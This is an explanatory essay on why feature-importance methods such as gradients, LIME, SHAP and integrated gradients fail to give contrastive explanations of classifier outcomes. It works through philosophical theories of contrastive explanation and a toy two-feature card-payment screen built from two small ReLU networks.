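# Why feature importance does not fully explain why a classifier gave one outcome rather than another

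## Classifiers, feature importance and the two questions people ask

A classifier is a machine learning model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as emails into spam and not spam, loan applications into granted and refused, or photographs into species of bird. Feature importance, or attribution, is a common way to explain a particular prediction. It gives each part of the input a number for how much that part counted towards the prediction. But someone whose loan application has just been refused usually wants to know why the model refused it rather than granting it, or why the model refused theirs and granted a colleague's. An answer to either question is called a contrastive explanation. It is doubtful whether a list of importances can provide one, partly because of how a classifier arrives at a label.

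### From features to a label

A classifier works on features, which are numerical properties of the input, such as an applicant's income, the number of late repayments or the brightness of one pixel. A yes/no property becomes 1 or 0. The model uses the features to compute a score for each class, often a probability, and a separate step turns the scores into a label. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, part of the guide to the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, compares the first step to estimating the chance of rain and the second to deciding whether to take an umbrella. With two classes, the second step compares a score with a threshold. By default, scikit-learn predicts the positive class when its probability exceeds 0.5 or, for models whose scores are not probabilities, when the score exceeds 0. With more than two classes, the label is usually the class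 with the highest score.

A classifier's outcome depends on its threshold as well as its score. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a lesson for beginners, describes a spam filter that scores one email at 0.99 and another at 0.51. With a threshold of 0.5, both go into the spam folder, but with a threshold of 0.95, only the first does. The second email and the model that scored it are the same in both cases. A complete explanation of why that email reached the inbox therefore has to mention the threshold, which won't appear in a list of feature importances for the score because it isn't a feature.

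People set thresholds by weighing one kind of mistake against the other. Physicians who screen for tumours accept many false alarms to avoid missing a cancer, so they want a cut-off far below 0.5. scikit-learn also gives an example of an insurance company's classifier whose best threshold was around 0.02. When a bank screens card payments, missed fraud loses the amount of the payment and exposes the card to further fraudulent use, according to the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Cost-sensitive learning*. Blocking a legitimate payment annoys the customer and wastes an investigator's time, and either mistake can hurt the bank's reputation.

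### Decision boundaries and non-linear models

Each possible input can be represented as a point in a space with one axis for each feature. The decision boundary is the set of points where the label changes, either because the score equals the threshold or, with several classes, because the two highest scores tie. Asking why an input received one label rather than another is partly asking why it lies on its side of this boundary.

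In a linear classifier the boundary is simple. The score is a weighted sum,

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + c,

where each x is the value of a feature, each w is a fixed weight and c is a constant. If the weight on income is 2, one more unit of income adds 2 to the score of every applicant, rich or poor, in debt or out of it. With two features the boundary is a straight line, and with more it is a flat surface. (Logistic regression, a popular linear method, squeezes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1, but the squeezing preserves the order of the scores and so leaves the boundary straight.) For such a model the weights answer almost any question about two inputs. Take the difference between the inputs on each feature, multiply it by the weight, and the results add up exactly to the difference between the two scores.

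A model is non-linear when the effect of a feature depends on its own value or on the values of other features. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) treats these as two separate problems, curvature and dependence. Suppose you believe that a creature is a bee because you have heard that it has six legs and four wings. If you then hear that it has three wings, you will probably conclude that it lost one and still believe it is a bee. If you hear that it has two, you may decide it is a fly. This is curvature, because the loss of one wing has almost no effect on your belief and the loss of two has a large one. Now suppose you would accept that the creature is a spider only if it had both eight legs and no wings. This is dependence, because the effect of the legs depends on the wings. With a single weight for each feature, there is no good way to say whether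 your belief depends wholly on the legs, wholly on the wings, or weakly on both. Neural networks and large collections of decision trees are non-linear in both ways, and they are the models people most often want explained.

### What an importance list shows

A feature-importance method scores each feature by how much it counted towards one prediction, and usually ranks the features by score. For a refused loan, the output might be late repayments 0.42, income 0.31 and age of account 0.05.

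Such a list is a local explanation because it concerns one prediction, whereas a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all possible inputs. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that local explanations can mislead people who apply them beyond the case they were computed for. In a non-linear model, a feature that mattered a great deal for one applicant may matter little for the next, or may push the prediction the other way. A comparison between two applicants fits neither category well, because it concerns more than one prediction but far fewer than all of them.

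Saliency maps and sensitivity curves are closely related to the importance list. A saliency map highlights the pixels that counted most in an image. A sensitivity curve plots the score against one feature while the others stay fixed, for instance the probability of refusal as income rises from zero to a very high figure. Each of the three displays shows a single aspect of a model, either which inputs counted at one point or how the output responds when one input changes. The curve shows curvature better than the list does because it covers the whole response to that feature. It is no better at showing dependence on the other features, since the same curve might rise where it now falls if they had different values. None of the three shows the steps by which the model got from the input to the score.

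### Why this label, and why not the same label for both?

People seldom ask about a label in isolation. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to one another. Its first finding is that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, typically the one they had expected. The outcome that occurred is called the fact, and the alternative the questioner has in mind is called the foil. Questioners often leave the foil unspoken, although the right answer depends on it. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "Because she was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one when the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that just as well.

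Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, distinguishes two forms of contrastive question about a classifier. One is why the model gave a single input this label rather than that one. Miller's example is a program that correctly labels a picture of a crow. A good attribution would pick out the beak, feathers, wings, feet and colour. But if the user asks why the program answered "crow" instead of "magpie", most of that list is useless, because magpies also have beaks, feathers, wings and feet. The user needs to know how the two birds differ, such as in the magpie's white colouring. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, attributes this mismatch to the way researchers typically compute importance for one class at a time, which answers "why crow?" but not "why crow rather than magpie?" According to the paper, the contrastive question is the more natural one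 when a model has made a mistake, when it confuses two classes, or when the top two scores are close.

In the other form of the question, people ask why the model gave one label to one input and a different label to another. Both labels actually occurred, and the second input is the comparison case. In Miller's example table of creatures, a bee and a fly both have six legs, five eyes and compound eyes, but the bee has a stinger and four wings, while the fly has no stinger and two wings. Someone who asks why the model labelled their pictures differently needs to know about the stinger and the wings, but not the features they share. People can also ask this question about two versions of a model, for example when an update changes the label for the same input.

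The two questions need different answers, though they are easy to confuse because the comparison case usually received the label that serves as the foil. If an applicant asks why the bank refused her a loan rather than granting it, she might accept as an answer any change to her file that would have reversed the decision. If she asks why the bank refused her and granted her colleague's application, the answer has to come from the two actual files, which may differ in a dozen respects, most of them irrelevant. The second question also has an advantage for anyone studying the model's internals, because they can compare the intermediate values of two real runs. For the first question, there is no run in which her unchanged file led to a loan.

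Comparing two importance lists, one for each outcome, does not fully explain why a classifier gave one outcome rather than the other. Miller objects that two complete explanations side by side are not yet a contrastive one, since the reader still has to find the relevant difference. In *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees*, van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues (2018) identify a second problem, which even a careful reader could not fix from the lists alone. A feature can have the same rank in both lists but play an entirely different role in each. For example, the number of wings might rank first for both "bee" and "fly", and comparing the ranks would then wrongly suggest that wings have nothing to do with the difference.

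### A screen for card payments

A small example combines these difficulties. A bank screens card payments with a classifier that has two yes/no features. Feature a is whether the payment was made abroad, and feature b is whether the customer announced travel beforehand. The classifier flags a payment as suspicious when a and b differ, and clears it when they match.

| Where the payment comes from | Did the customer announce travel? | What the screen does |
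|---|---|---|
| Abroad (case A) | No | Flags it |
| Abroad (case B) | Yes | Clears it |
| Home | No | Clears it |
| Home | Yes | Flags it |

The last row makes sense, though it may look odd, because the customer said she would be away and somebody is using her card in a shop near her house. The other rows resemble advice that banks have given. Chase's *Do I need to notify a credit card company when traveling?* warns that charges from a new state or country may look like fraud to a card issuer that hasn't been told about a trip, and U.S. Bank asks travellers to announce their plans because this reduces declined payments. Real screens have since changed. On another page, *using a credit card abroad*, Chase calls travel notices outdated and says it no longer accepts them because fraud detection has improved. The two-feature screen is a simplified example, useful because anyone can check all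 of its behaviour by eye.

The screen is small, but no linear model can reproduce it. Because the screen flags A and clears B, an announcement of travel must lower the suspicion score of a payment abroad from above the threshold to below it, but it must also raise the score of a payment at home from below the threshold to above it. A linear model can't do both, because in it an announcement shifts the score by the same amount in the same direction wherever the payment comes from. If the four kinds of payment are drawn as the corners of a square, the suspicious ones are diagonally opposite, and no straight line separates them from the other two. The screen's non-linearity comes entirely from the way the effect of one feature depends on the value of the other, since a yes/no feature takes only two values and its effect therefore can't curve.

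The customer in case A can now ask both questions. Why did the screen flag my payment rather than clear it? And why did it flag mine but clear the payment in case B, which also came from abroad? The cases differ in a single feature: the customer in B announced her travel and the customer in A did not. That is part of the answer to the second question, but more than one rule would produce these two outcomes. A simpler, linear rule that flags foreign payments without an announcement and clears everything else would also flag A and clear B. The two rules differ only on the payment at home by a customer who had said that she would be away, so someone who knows only how A and B differ cannot tell which rule the bank is using.

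Knowing the rule would not settle everything either, because engineers can build the same screen as two different networks that reach the same four labels through different internal steps. Larger models show a related effect. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), a comparison of models that make the same predictions, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026)

 reports that such models nevertheless credited different features in more than a third of cases. The pattern held across several datasets and under both SHAP and LIME, two widely used importance methods. Models that agree on a set of predictions may still disagree on inputs that nobody tried, so the finding does not isolate a difference in internal route. It does mean that an outcome alone does not fix the list that explains it.

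An importance list for case A can rank only the payment from abroad and the lack of a travel announcement from the customer. A list for case B can rank the same payment from abroad and the announcement. What do these lists leave unexplained about why the screen flagged A and cleared B? Can another kind of explanation account for it?

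## What a full contrastive explanation has to contain

Identifying what an importance list leaves unexplained requires a standard for a complete explanation. Philosophers working on that standard started from the fact that most events have far too many causes to list. David Lewis's *Causal Explanation* gives the example of a car crash caused jointly by an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car. Each of these had its own causes, so the history of the crash also includes the availability of petrol and the birth of the driver's paternal grandmother. Lewis argues that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history. The whole explanation would be the whole truth about that history, but he thinks it very unlikely that anyone could ever know it or pass it on.

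Any explanation people give is therefore selective, and the contrast in the question guides what they include. Bas van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980) formalizes a why-question as a topic (what happened), a contrast class (a set of alternatives that includes the topic) and a relation that determines what counts as relevant. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam rather than someone else, why the apple rather than some other fruit, or why he ate it rather than leaving it on the tree. Peter Lipton's *Making a Difference* gives the example of a famine in India. A drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than in other years, while the government's failure to store food may explain why it struck India rather than other countries. Both are causes of the famine, but neither is a good answer to the other question.

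The philosopher Germund Hesslow also held that a causal question presupposes a contrast. The psychologist Hilton (1991), who drew on Hesslow's work, considers the American decision to drop the atomic bomb on Japan. The two countries had to be at war for the bombing to happen, but they are also at war in the alternative where nobody drops the bomb. The war therefore does not explain why the United States dropped the bomb rather than not dropping it, and it belongs to the background.

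### Lewis's test and Lipton's difference condition

Under Lewis's test, an explanation of why E happened rather than F cites a cause of E that would not have been a cause of F if F had happened. For example, Lewis went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979. His invitation from Monash passes the test because it would not have caused a trip to Oxford. His wish to visit friends fails because he had good friends in both places.

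Lipton objects that Lewis's test accepts too many explanations. If Oxford had invited Lewis as well, the invitation from Monash would no longer explain his choice, yet it would still pass. The problem also arises when the fact and the foil concern different people. Smith has paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones does not. Smith's syphilis could never have given Jones paresis, so it passes the test even if Jones had syphilis too, in which case it does not explain the difference between them. Restating the test in terms of kinds of cause rather than particular causes would make it reject good explanations. If Lewis travels only where he is invited, an invitation would also have been a cause of a trip to Oxford, so the restated test rejects the invitation from Monash even when Oxford did not invite him.

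Lipton's own proposal, the difference condition, is that explaining why P rather than Q requires citing a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q's absence. Syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones has paresis only if Jones had no syphilis, and the Monash invitation explains Lewis's choice only if Oxford sent none. Lipton took the idea from John Stuart Mill's method of difference, a rule for finding causes by comparing a case where the effect occurs with a similar case where it doesn't and looking for what only the first has. Unlike Lewis, who compares what happened with what would have happened, Lipton looks for a difference within what did happen.

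Lewis's test and Lipton's condition give different results when someone asks why the payment screen flagged A, the foreign payment without a travel announcement, but cleared B, the foreign payment with one. A's foreign origin passes Lewis's test as part of the reason, because it could not have caused a flag on B, which is a different payment. It fails Lipton's condition because B also came from abroad, whereas the missing announcement meets that condition because B had an announcement.

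### Whether a contrast is more than two facts

Dennis Temple and David-Hillel Ruben doubted in the late 1980s that contrastive questions need a theory of their own. They suggested that "P rather than Q" might mean only "P and not Q", so one could explain P in the ordinary way and then point out that P ruled out Q. The suggestion is tempting for a classifier because its labels exclude one another. Once we have explained why the program answered "crow", it follows that it did not answer "magpie".

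Lipton replies first that many contrasts involve events that could both have occurred. Smith's paresis did not prevent Jones from getting it too, so no explanation of Smith's illness, however thorough, shows why Jones stayed well. Second, even when fact and foil exclude each other, changing the foil can turn a good answer into a bad one. If Johnson wins a race at high altitude, the altitude may explain why he beat Christie, who runs badly there, but it won't explain why he beat Williams, who also runs well at altitude. If Temple were right, whatever explained Johnson's victory over one rival would explain his victory over all of them.

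These replies have more force for some questions about classifiers than for others. A flag on payment A does not prevent a flag on payment B, so Temple's analysis cannot handle a comparison between the two payments. When one input could receive any of three or more labels, the foil can change, and Lipton's point about Johnson applies. But if a screen has only two labels and the customer asks about one payment, "flagged rather than cleared" is hard to tell apart from "flagged and not cleared", and Temple's reading is most plausible. Later philosophers have defended a milder view, on which explaining a contrast includes, at least in part, explaining the plain fact.

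Lipton thinks that a question about two cases is often an indirect question about one. When we ask why Smith rather than Jones fell ill, we would really like to know how Smith's history would have differed if he had stayed well, and Jones is an available stand-in for that healthy Smith. Lipton thinks we ask indirectly because the direct question is so vague. Usually, many different earlier changes could have led to the other outcome. In case A, the screen would have cleared the payment if the customer had announced her travel or if she had stayed at home. Payment B removes this vagueness by supplying a definite alternative.

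Lipton lists several gaps in his account. It needs a principled way to match events in one history with events in the other, since Cambridge's not inviting Lewis doesn't explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. It works smoothly only when there are two actual cases. It also has to say what an explanation requires when there are several differences, some reinforcing and some opposing each other. He offers no solution to these problems, and the last occurs in even a very small neural network.

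### Miller's definitions

Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* turned the difference condition into a definition precise enough for a computer program. It builds on structural causal models, which represent a system as variables joined by equations. Some variables take their values from outside the system, and the equations compute the rest. For a classifier, the features come from outside and the label is computed last. Roughly, a set of values is a cause of an outcome if changing those values, perhaps while holding some others fixed, would have prevented the outcome. A partial cause is any part of such a set.

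For a question about a single input, Miller's answer is a pair of settings of the same variables. One member, X = x, gives their actual values, and the other, X = y, gives the values that go with the foil. The pair is a contrastive cause if it meets five conditions:

- CAC1: X = x is a partial cause of the fact in the actual situation.
- CAC2: The foil did not occur.
- CAC3: There is some altered situation, reached by setting certain variables to other values, in which X = y is a partial cause of the foil.
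- CAC4: The two settings have no value in common, so that every variable in the answer differs between them.
- CAC5: No larger set of variables meets the other four conditions.

His table of creatures illustrates the conditions. Suppose that a classifier labels a picture by matching its features to a creature's row in the table. It answers "bee", and someone asks why it didn't answer "fly". All five of the bee's features in the table helped to produce the label, so all five meet CAC1. CAC2 holds because the answer wasn't "fly". CAC3 holds because, if the picture were altered to fit the fly's row, the new values would help to produce "fly". CAC4 excludes the number of legs, the number of eyes and the compound eyes, because their values are the same for both creatures. CAC5 requires the explanation to include both remaining differences, so the full answer is that the bee has a stinger and four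 wings, whereas a fly has no stinger and two wings. If the foil were a creature with two eyes, the explanation would also include the number of eyes.

When the question compares two actual inputs, the explanation doesn't require an imagined situation. X = x must be a partial cause of one input's label, and X = y must be a partial cause of the other's. Again, the values must differ and the set must be as large as possible. For a picture of a bee and a picture of a fly, the answer is the same pair as before. For payments A and B, the answer is the absence of the announcement in one case and its presence in the other.

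Miller's pairs of values cover more kinds of difference than Lipton's wording does. Lipton looks for something present on one side and absent on the other, which suits invitations and infections. It does not suit a difference in number, such as four wings rather than two, which a pair of values can also express. The definitions leave open which variables belong in the causal model. If the model has only features and a label, it yields answers about features. If it also has variables for the steps between them, the same conditions pick out differences among those steps.

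### Why the difference may not be enough

A list of differences can satisfy Lipton's condition and still leave the reader puzzled. Mahmood, Sharma and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Rethinking Explanations* when they applied the condition to description logic, a formal language for stating facts and rules about individuals and classes that is used in medical databases, among other places. In their example, the question is why a company hired Alice and not Bob. The company hires anyone who is qualified and an AI expert, and anyone who publishes on an AI topic counts as an AI expert. Alice and Bob are both qualified, but Alice publishes on machine learning, which is an AI topic, and Bob publishes on mathematics, which isn't.

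A direct translation of Lipton's difference condition combines the reasons that got Alice hired with whatever is missing in Bob's case. One of several additions that would have got Bob hired is the statement that mathematics is an AI topic. This is baffling as an explanation unless the reader also knows that Bob publishes on mathematics, which the translated condition leaves out because it is true and so isn't missing. Mahmood and colleagues conclude that the difference condition alone may not fully explain the difference. They add that an explanation should separate what is true of the foil from what is missing, and should drop facts that are alike on both sides, such as Alice's and Bob's qualifications. When several explanations remain, they prefer one that accounts for Bob by the same rule as for Alice. If the company would also count people who work in AI as experts, "Bob did not publish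 on machine learning" is better than "Bob did not work in machine learning", because Alice got the job by publishing.

Their rules are explicit and written by people, unlike those of a trained classifier, and they say that definitions from machine learning do not carry over directly to their setting. The difficulty still arises on the payment screen, in a sharper form. The difference condition excludes the foreign origin of payments A and B because they share it. But an announcement clears a payment only if the payment comes from abroad. Someone who learns only that B had an announcement and A had none could easily conclude that announcements make payments safer in general, which is false of this screen. A feature that does not distinguish two cases can still be necessary for understanding why the difference between them had the effect it did.

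### A rule that covers both cases

The customer lacks a rule that connects the difference with the outcomes. James Woodward's account of explanation is the most useful here. Woodward holds that explanations answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI* (Buijsman, 2022) applies his account to machine learning. An explanation of why a variable Y has the value y consists of a generalisation that relates changes in some variable X to changes in Y, and the statement that X has the value x. The explanation must be at least approximately true. The generalisation must give y when X is x, and it must also give the correct value of Y for at least one other value of X at which Y differs from y.

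Buijsman illustrates the role of the generalisation with a baseball that breaks a window. He thinks "If the ball had been slower, the window would not have broken" seems to explain something only because we supply the rule that glass breaks when objects hit it above a certain speed. "If the Earth had had a different mass, the window would not have broken" can be equally true, since with enough gravity the ball would have dropped before it reached the glass, but a listener who can't supply the physics learns almost nothing from it. Classifiers produce real examples of this. One image model labelled a picture of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel as a banana, but got it right when the shovel was red or blue. The colour did make the difference, but this is baffling until somebody proposes a rule, such as that the model answers "banana" when a picture is mostly yellow.

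In Buijsman's format, both sides of the explanation contain a contrast, so one input rather than another explains one output rather than another. For example, the window broke rather than staying whole because the ball moved at its actual speed rather than a lower one. Under a rule that gives the right label for both payments, the screen flagged A rather than clearing it as it cleared B because there was no announcement rather than an announcement.

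Woodward's minimum is low, however. The simpler linear rule, which flags only foreign payments without an announcement, meets it in the form that Buijsman first states for algorithms, because the rule is right about A and B. Yet the rule gets one of the four kinds of payment wrong. Buijsman treats such cases as a matter of depth, where a generalisation explains better if it is more accurate, broader in scope or more abstract. A complete answer for the screen therefore needs the rule that holds for all four kinds of payment.

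Breadth and accuracy are not enough for a full explanation, because a lookup table that pairs every possible input with its output has both. Buijsman thinks such a table explains little, partly because of the variables it uses. He borrows Woodward's example of a pigeon trained to peck at red things. If it pecks at a scarlet card, "because the card was red" is a better explanation than "because the card was scarlet", since it also covers crimson cards. The four-row table for the payment screen is complete, but "flag the payment when the two facts don't match" is a better explanation. It replaces two variables with one, whether the facts match, and makes the odd-looking last row of the table as easy to understand as the others.

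Even a perfect rule may leave out how the system gets from input to output. Buijsman notes in passing that Woodward raised this point about the ideal gas law, which physicists used to calculate many cases while they long misunderstood the underlying mechanics. A neural network's mechanics can be inspected, at least in principle, because the computer has to calculate every intermediate value.

### Causes, or only calculations?

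Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, argues that strictly speaking there are no causes inside a network. Electrical charges on a chip cause other charges, but someone who asks why a model gave a certain output seldom wants to hear about the chip. The same model would give the same output on any machine that ran it without faults. On this view a model is an abstract object, essentially a mathematical function with a specification for computing it, and abstract objects have no causal effects on each other.

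Buijsman keeps most of Woodward's account but replaces causation with counterfactual dependence. The output depends on the input, since a different input could have produced a different output. It also depends on the internal parts, since changing an artificial neuron could alter the output even with the input held fixed. One difficulty is that mathematics has no direction. One can often work back from a calculation's result to its input, and many methods do this when they search for an input that would yield a chosen label. But the fact that a screen flagged a payment doesn't explain why the payment came from abroad. Buijsman finds the direction in the order of execution. Whenever the program runs, some values must be available before others can use them, so changing an early value can affect later ones but not the reverse.

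The argument requires only small changes to the theory of contrast. "Cause" in the difference condition becomes "a value on which the output depends", and "history" becomes the series of steps from input to output. Unlike the history of Lewis's car crash, a network's run on one input has a beginning and an end, and a computer can record all of it. A model also has a longer history, since its training data and settings determined which function it computes, and one may ask why it came to compute this function rather than another. Buijsman's example is face recognition that worked far less well on dark skin because the training pictures showed mostly light-skinned people. Like the war in Hilton's example, this longer history is not part of the answer for payments A and B, because both went through the same trained network and so share all of it.

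### Three levels of answer, and two networks

The theories so far identify three things that an answer about two cases can supply. Lipton's condition and Miller's definitions, applied to features, give the *input difference*, meaning the inputs that differ between the cases and matter to the outcomes. Woodward and Buijsman add the *covering rule*, which yields both outcomes. Applying Miller's conditions to the model's intermediate values gives the *path difference*, meaning the internal steps that differ and produce the two outcomes.

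The covering rule doesn't determine the path difference, so the path difference adds information to the explanation. Two small networks for the payment screen show this. Both use ReLU, a standard building block that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Let a be 1 if the payment comes from abroad and 0 otherwise, and let b be 1 if travel was announced and 0 otherwise. Each network computes two hidden values, combines them into a score, and flags the payment if the score exceeds 0.5.

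Network 1: score = ReLU(a + b) − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1)

Network 2: score = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

In the table, the hidden values are the results of the two ReLU units in each formula, before the network combines them.

| Payment | a, b | Hidden values in network 1 | Hidden values in network 2 | Score in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abroad, no announcement (case A) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 (flag) |
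| Abroad, announcement (case B) | 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 (clear) |
| Home, no announcement | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 (clear) |
| Home, announcement | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 (flag) |

The two networks give the same output for every payment the bank can send them. For both, the input difference between A and B is the announcement, and the covering rule is to flag mismatches. But they compute the score differently. The first unit of network 1 counts the yes answers, which number one for payment A and two for payment B. When the count reaches two, the second unit switches on and the network subtracts twice that unit's value, which cancels B's score (2 − 2 = 0). Network 2 has no cancelling unit. Its first unit detects a foreign payment without an announcement, and its second detects an announcement without a foreign payment. A sets off the first detector, while B sets off neither and so scores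 zero.

Network 1 classifies B as harmless because a hidden unit switches on, whereas network 2 does so because one switches off. The networks also group the payments differently. In network 1, case A and the suspicious payment at home produce the same hidden-unit values, 1 and 0, while the two harmless payments produce different values but both score zero. In network 2, the harmless payments produce the same hidden-unit values and the suspicious ones produce different values.

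Lipton's difference condition fits network 2, where the active detector in A is a cause of the flag and nothing corresponds to it in B. The condition is harder to apply to network 1. The counting unit pushes A's score above the threshold, but it is also active in B, and twice as strongly. That difference alone would give B a higher score than A, but the cancelling unit outweighs it. Lipton left open this kind of case, in which several differences work against each other. Anyone who explains the flag on A also has to cite an absence, because the cancelling unit is active only in B. Miller's pairs of values handle this case better, since they can record that the hidden values were 1 and 0 in A and 2 and 1 in B. But they do not record which of the two changes decided the outcome, because that depends on the arithmetic that combines the values.

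Even if the two networks give the same labels, the engineer who maintains the screen has reason to care how it computes them, though the customer may not, because the networks fail in different ways. If a fault holds the cancelling unit of network 1 at zero, B's score becomes 2 and the screen flags a harmless payment. If a fault holds the first detector of network 2 at zero, the screen clears A and may let a fraudulent payment through.

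Two networks can compute the same rule by different paths even when the features are not limited to yes and no. Networks 1 and 2 do need that limit to agree. If both features were one half, network 1 would return 1 and network 2 would return 0, so a rule covering such values would tell them apart. That case never arises here, because a payment is either made abroad or not. But the formula 2·ReLU(a − b) − (a − b) gives the same score as network 2 for any numbers, and it uses one ReLU unit and a subtraction instead of two detectors.

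Raw hidden values can also exaggerate a difference. An engineer could double the output of the counting unit in network 1 and halve the weight applied to it. The hidden values for A would change from 1 and 0 to 2 and 0, but the screen would still work the same way. A path difference should therefore describe what the steps do, such as counting, detecting or cancelling, and how they lead to the score. This is easy for a network with two hidden units, but for one with millions it takes most of the effort.

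### What "full" can mean

Asking for a full explanation is in tension with asking for a contrastive one. Lipton and Miller both value contrastive questions partly because the explainer can leave out everything the two sides share, so the answer needs less than two complete histories. If "full" meant every intermediate value in both runs, the explanation would lose this advantage and become Lewis's whole explanation, given once for each run. Such a record is obtainable for a classifier, unlike for a car crash, but it would not help much. The answer would be somewhere among a great many numbers that had no bearing on why the outcomes differed, and Miller's complaint about explanations set side by side would fully apply.

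A full contrastive explanation should be complete about the difference between the two outcomes. It should identify the inputs that differ and matter, give a rule that yields both outcomes, and trace the internal steps whose differences lead from those inputs to the two labels. It should include shared conditions only where the difference would not have had its effect without them, as with the foreign origin of the two payments, and leave out everything else. Many good answers will fall short of this standard because the person asking needs less. A customer who only wants her next payment abroad to go through needs just the input difference, while one who wants to know what will happen to her card at home also needs the rule that yields both outcomes.

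The full answer for payments A and B is short. Both came from abroad, but only B's customer had announced her travel. The screen flags a payment when its origin and the announcement don't match, so it flagged A and cleared B. If the bank runs network 1, the screen counted one yes for A and left the score unchanged. It counted two for B, which switched on a unit that cancelled the score. If the bank runs network 2, A set off a detector for unannounced foreign payments and B set off no detector. The customer could not tell from the labels which account is true of her bank.

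## What feature importance computes and where the contrast is lost

Importance lists for payments A and B may help explain why the screen flagged one and cleared the other, but how much they help depends on what the numbers measure. Four of the best-known ways to compute them are gradient saliency, LIME, Shapley values (usually through a tool called SHAP) and integrated gradients. Each takes a model f and an input x and returns one number per feature.

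### Four ways to compute an importance

The simplest measure is the gradient, ∂f/∂xⱼ, the rate at which the score changes when feature j changes by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. For a linear model, this is the feature's weight. For an image, people often ignore the gradient's sign and plot its size at each pixel as a saliency map.

In the payment screen, the slopes at payment A depend on the network. Network 2 has slopes of 1 for foreign origin and −1 for the announcement, which correctly suggests that an announcement would have lowered the score. In network 1, the cancelling unit is exactly at the point where it switches on, so it has no definite slope there. Software commonly uses 0 at such a point, which gives slopes of 1 and 1. These slopes suggest that an announcement would have made A more suspicious, when it would have cleared the payment. A payment is either announced or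 not, so the gradient here depends on how each network behaves between the inputs that can occur.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, fits a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates a complex one near a single input. It makes altered copies of the input by switching features off, which means replacing their actual values with others, and runs the model on every copy. It then looks for the weighted sum that best matches the model's scores, paying more attention to copies that resemble the original. In symbols, it chooses the weights w that minimise

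Σ π(z) · (f(z) − w₀ − w₁z₁ − … − wₙzₙ)²,

where z is a copy, zⱼ is 1 if feature j is on and 0 if it is off, f(z) is the model's score for the copy, and π(z) is the copy's closeness to the original. An extra penalty can keep the list short. The weights are the importances.

For payment B, with "off" coded as 0, the original scores 0, the two copies with one feature off score 1, and the copy with both off scores 0. If their closeness to the original is 1, ½, ½ and ¼, the surrogate's best-fitting weights are −⅓ for each feature. The signs are right, since removing either feature alone raises the score. But the surrogate gives its highest score, 8/9, to the copy with both features off. That copy is an unannounced payment at home, which the screen clears.

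Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a payout among players who earned it together. For a classifier the players are the features. Start from a baseline, give the features their actual values one at a time, and note how much the score changes at each step. Because the changes depend on the order, repeat this for every order and average. The formula is

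φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ],

where the sum covers every set S of features that leaves out j, n is the number of features, and v(S) is the score when the features in S have their actual values and the rest come from the baseline. If the baseline is a collection of inputs, v(S) is an average over them. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. Ten features already have 3,628,800 orders, so SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, approximates the average by sampling.

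Integrated gradients move all the features together instead, along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x. The attribution of a feature is the distance it moves multiplied by its average slope along the line:

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

This avoids one weakness of the plain gradient. Suppose a risk score rises by 0.2 with each late repayment up to five, and then stays at 1. For an applicant with eight late repayments, the gradient is 0, as if the late repayments didn't matter. Between a baseline of no late repayments and the applicant's eight, the average slope is 0.125, and multiplying it by 8 gives the full score of 1.

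The table shows what each method returns for the two payments. The gradient rows use a slope of 0 at corners, and the LIME row uses the closeness values above with no penalty.

| Method | List for A (foreign origin, announcement) | List for B (foreign origin, announcement) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, network 1 | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| Gradient, network 2 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| LIME, "off" means 0 | 1, 0 | −⅓, −⅓ |
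| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0), either network | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Shapley values, baseline the average of all four inputs | ¼, ¼ | −¼, −¼ |

No row singles out the announcement as what separates A from B, although it is the only feature on which they differ.

### The comparison nobody asked for

Shapley values and integrated gradients both satisfy completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the model's score for the input minus its score (or average score) for the baseline. The attributions therefore explain a contrast, namely why the model gave this score rather than the baseline's. But the person reading them seldom chose the baseline and may not know what it was.

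Mittelstadt and colleagues put the problem as "the contribution compared to what?" The question is easy to answer for word counts in a document, where 0 means that the word is missing, but not for salary in a loan model that accepts only valid salaries, because some other salary has to take its place. For images, the choice of baseline can change what appears to matter. If the baseline is a grey picture, grey pixels seem to have no effect. If it is a blurred copy of the same picture, only fine texture seems to count, and the classifier appears to ignore colour.

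On the payment screen, (0, 0) is a natural baseline because it stands for an ordinary payment at home without an announcement. For payment A, foreign origin raises the score from 0 to 1 in either order. The announcement is absent in both A and the baseline, so it changes nothing, and the list is (1, 0). For payment B, the first feature raises the score to 1 and the second brings it back to 0. Each feature therefore contributes +1 in one order and −1 in the other, which averages to 0. From A's list to B's, foreign origin falls from 1 to 0 while the announcement stays at 0. Comparing the lists therefore suggests that foreign origin explains the different outcomes, although both payments are foreign and only the announcement differs.

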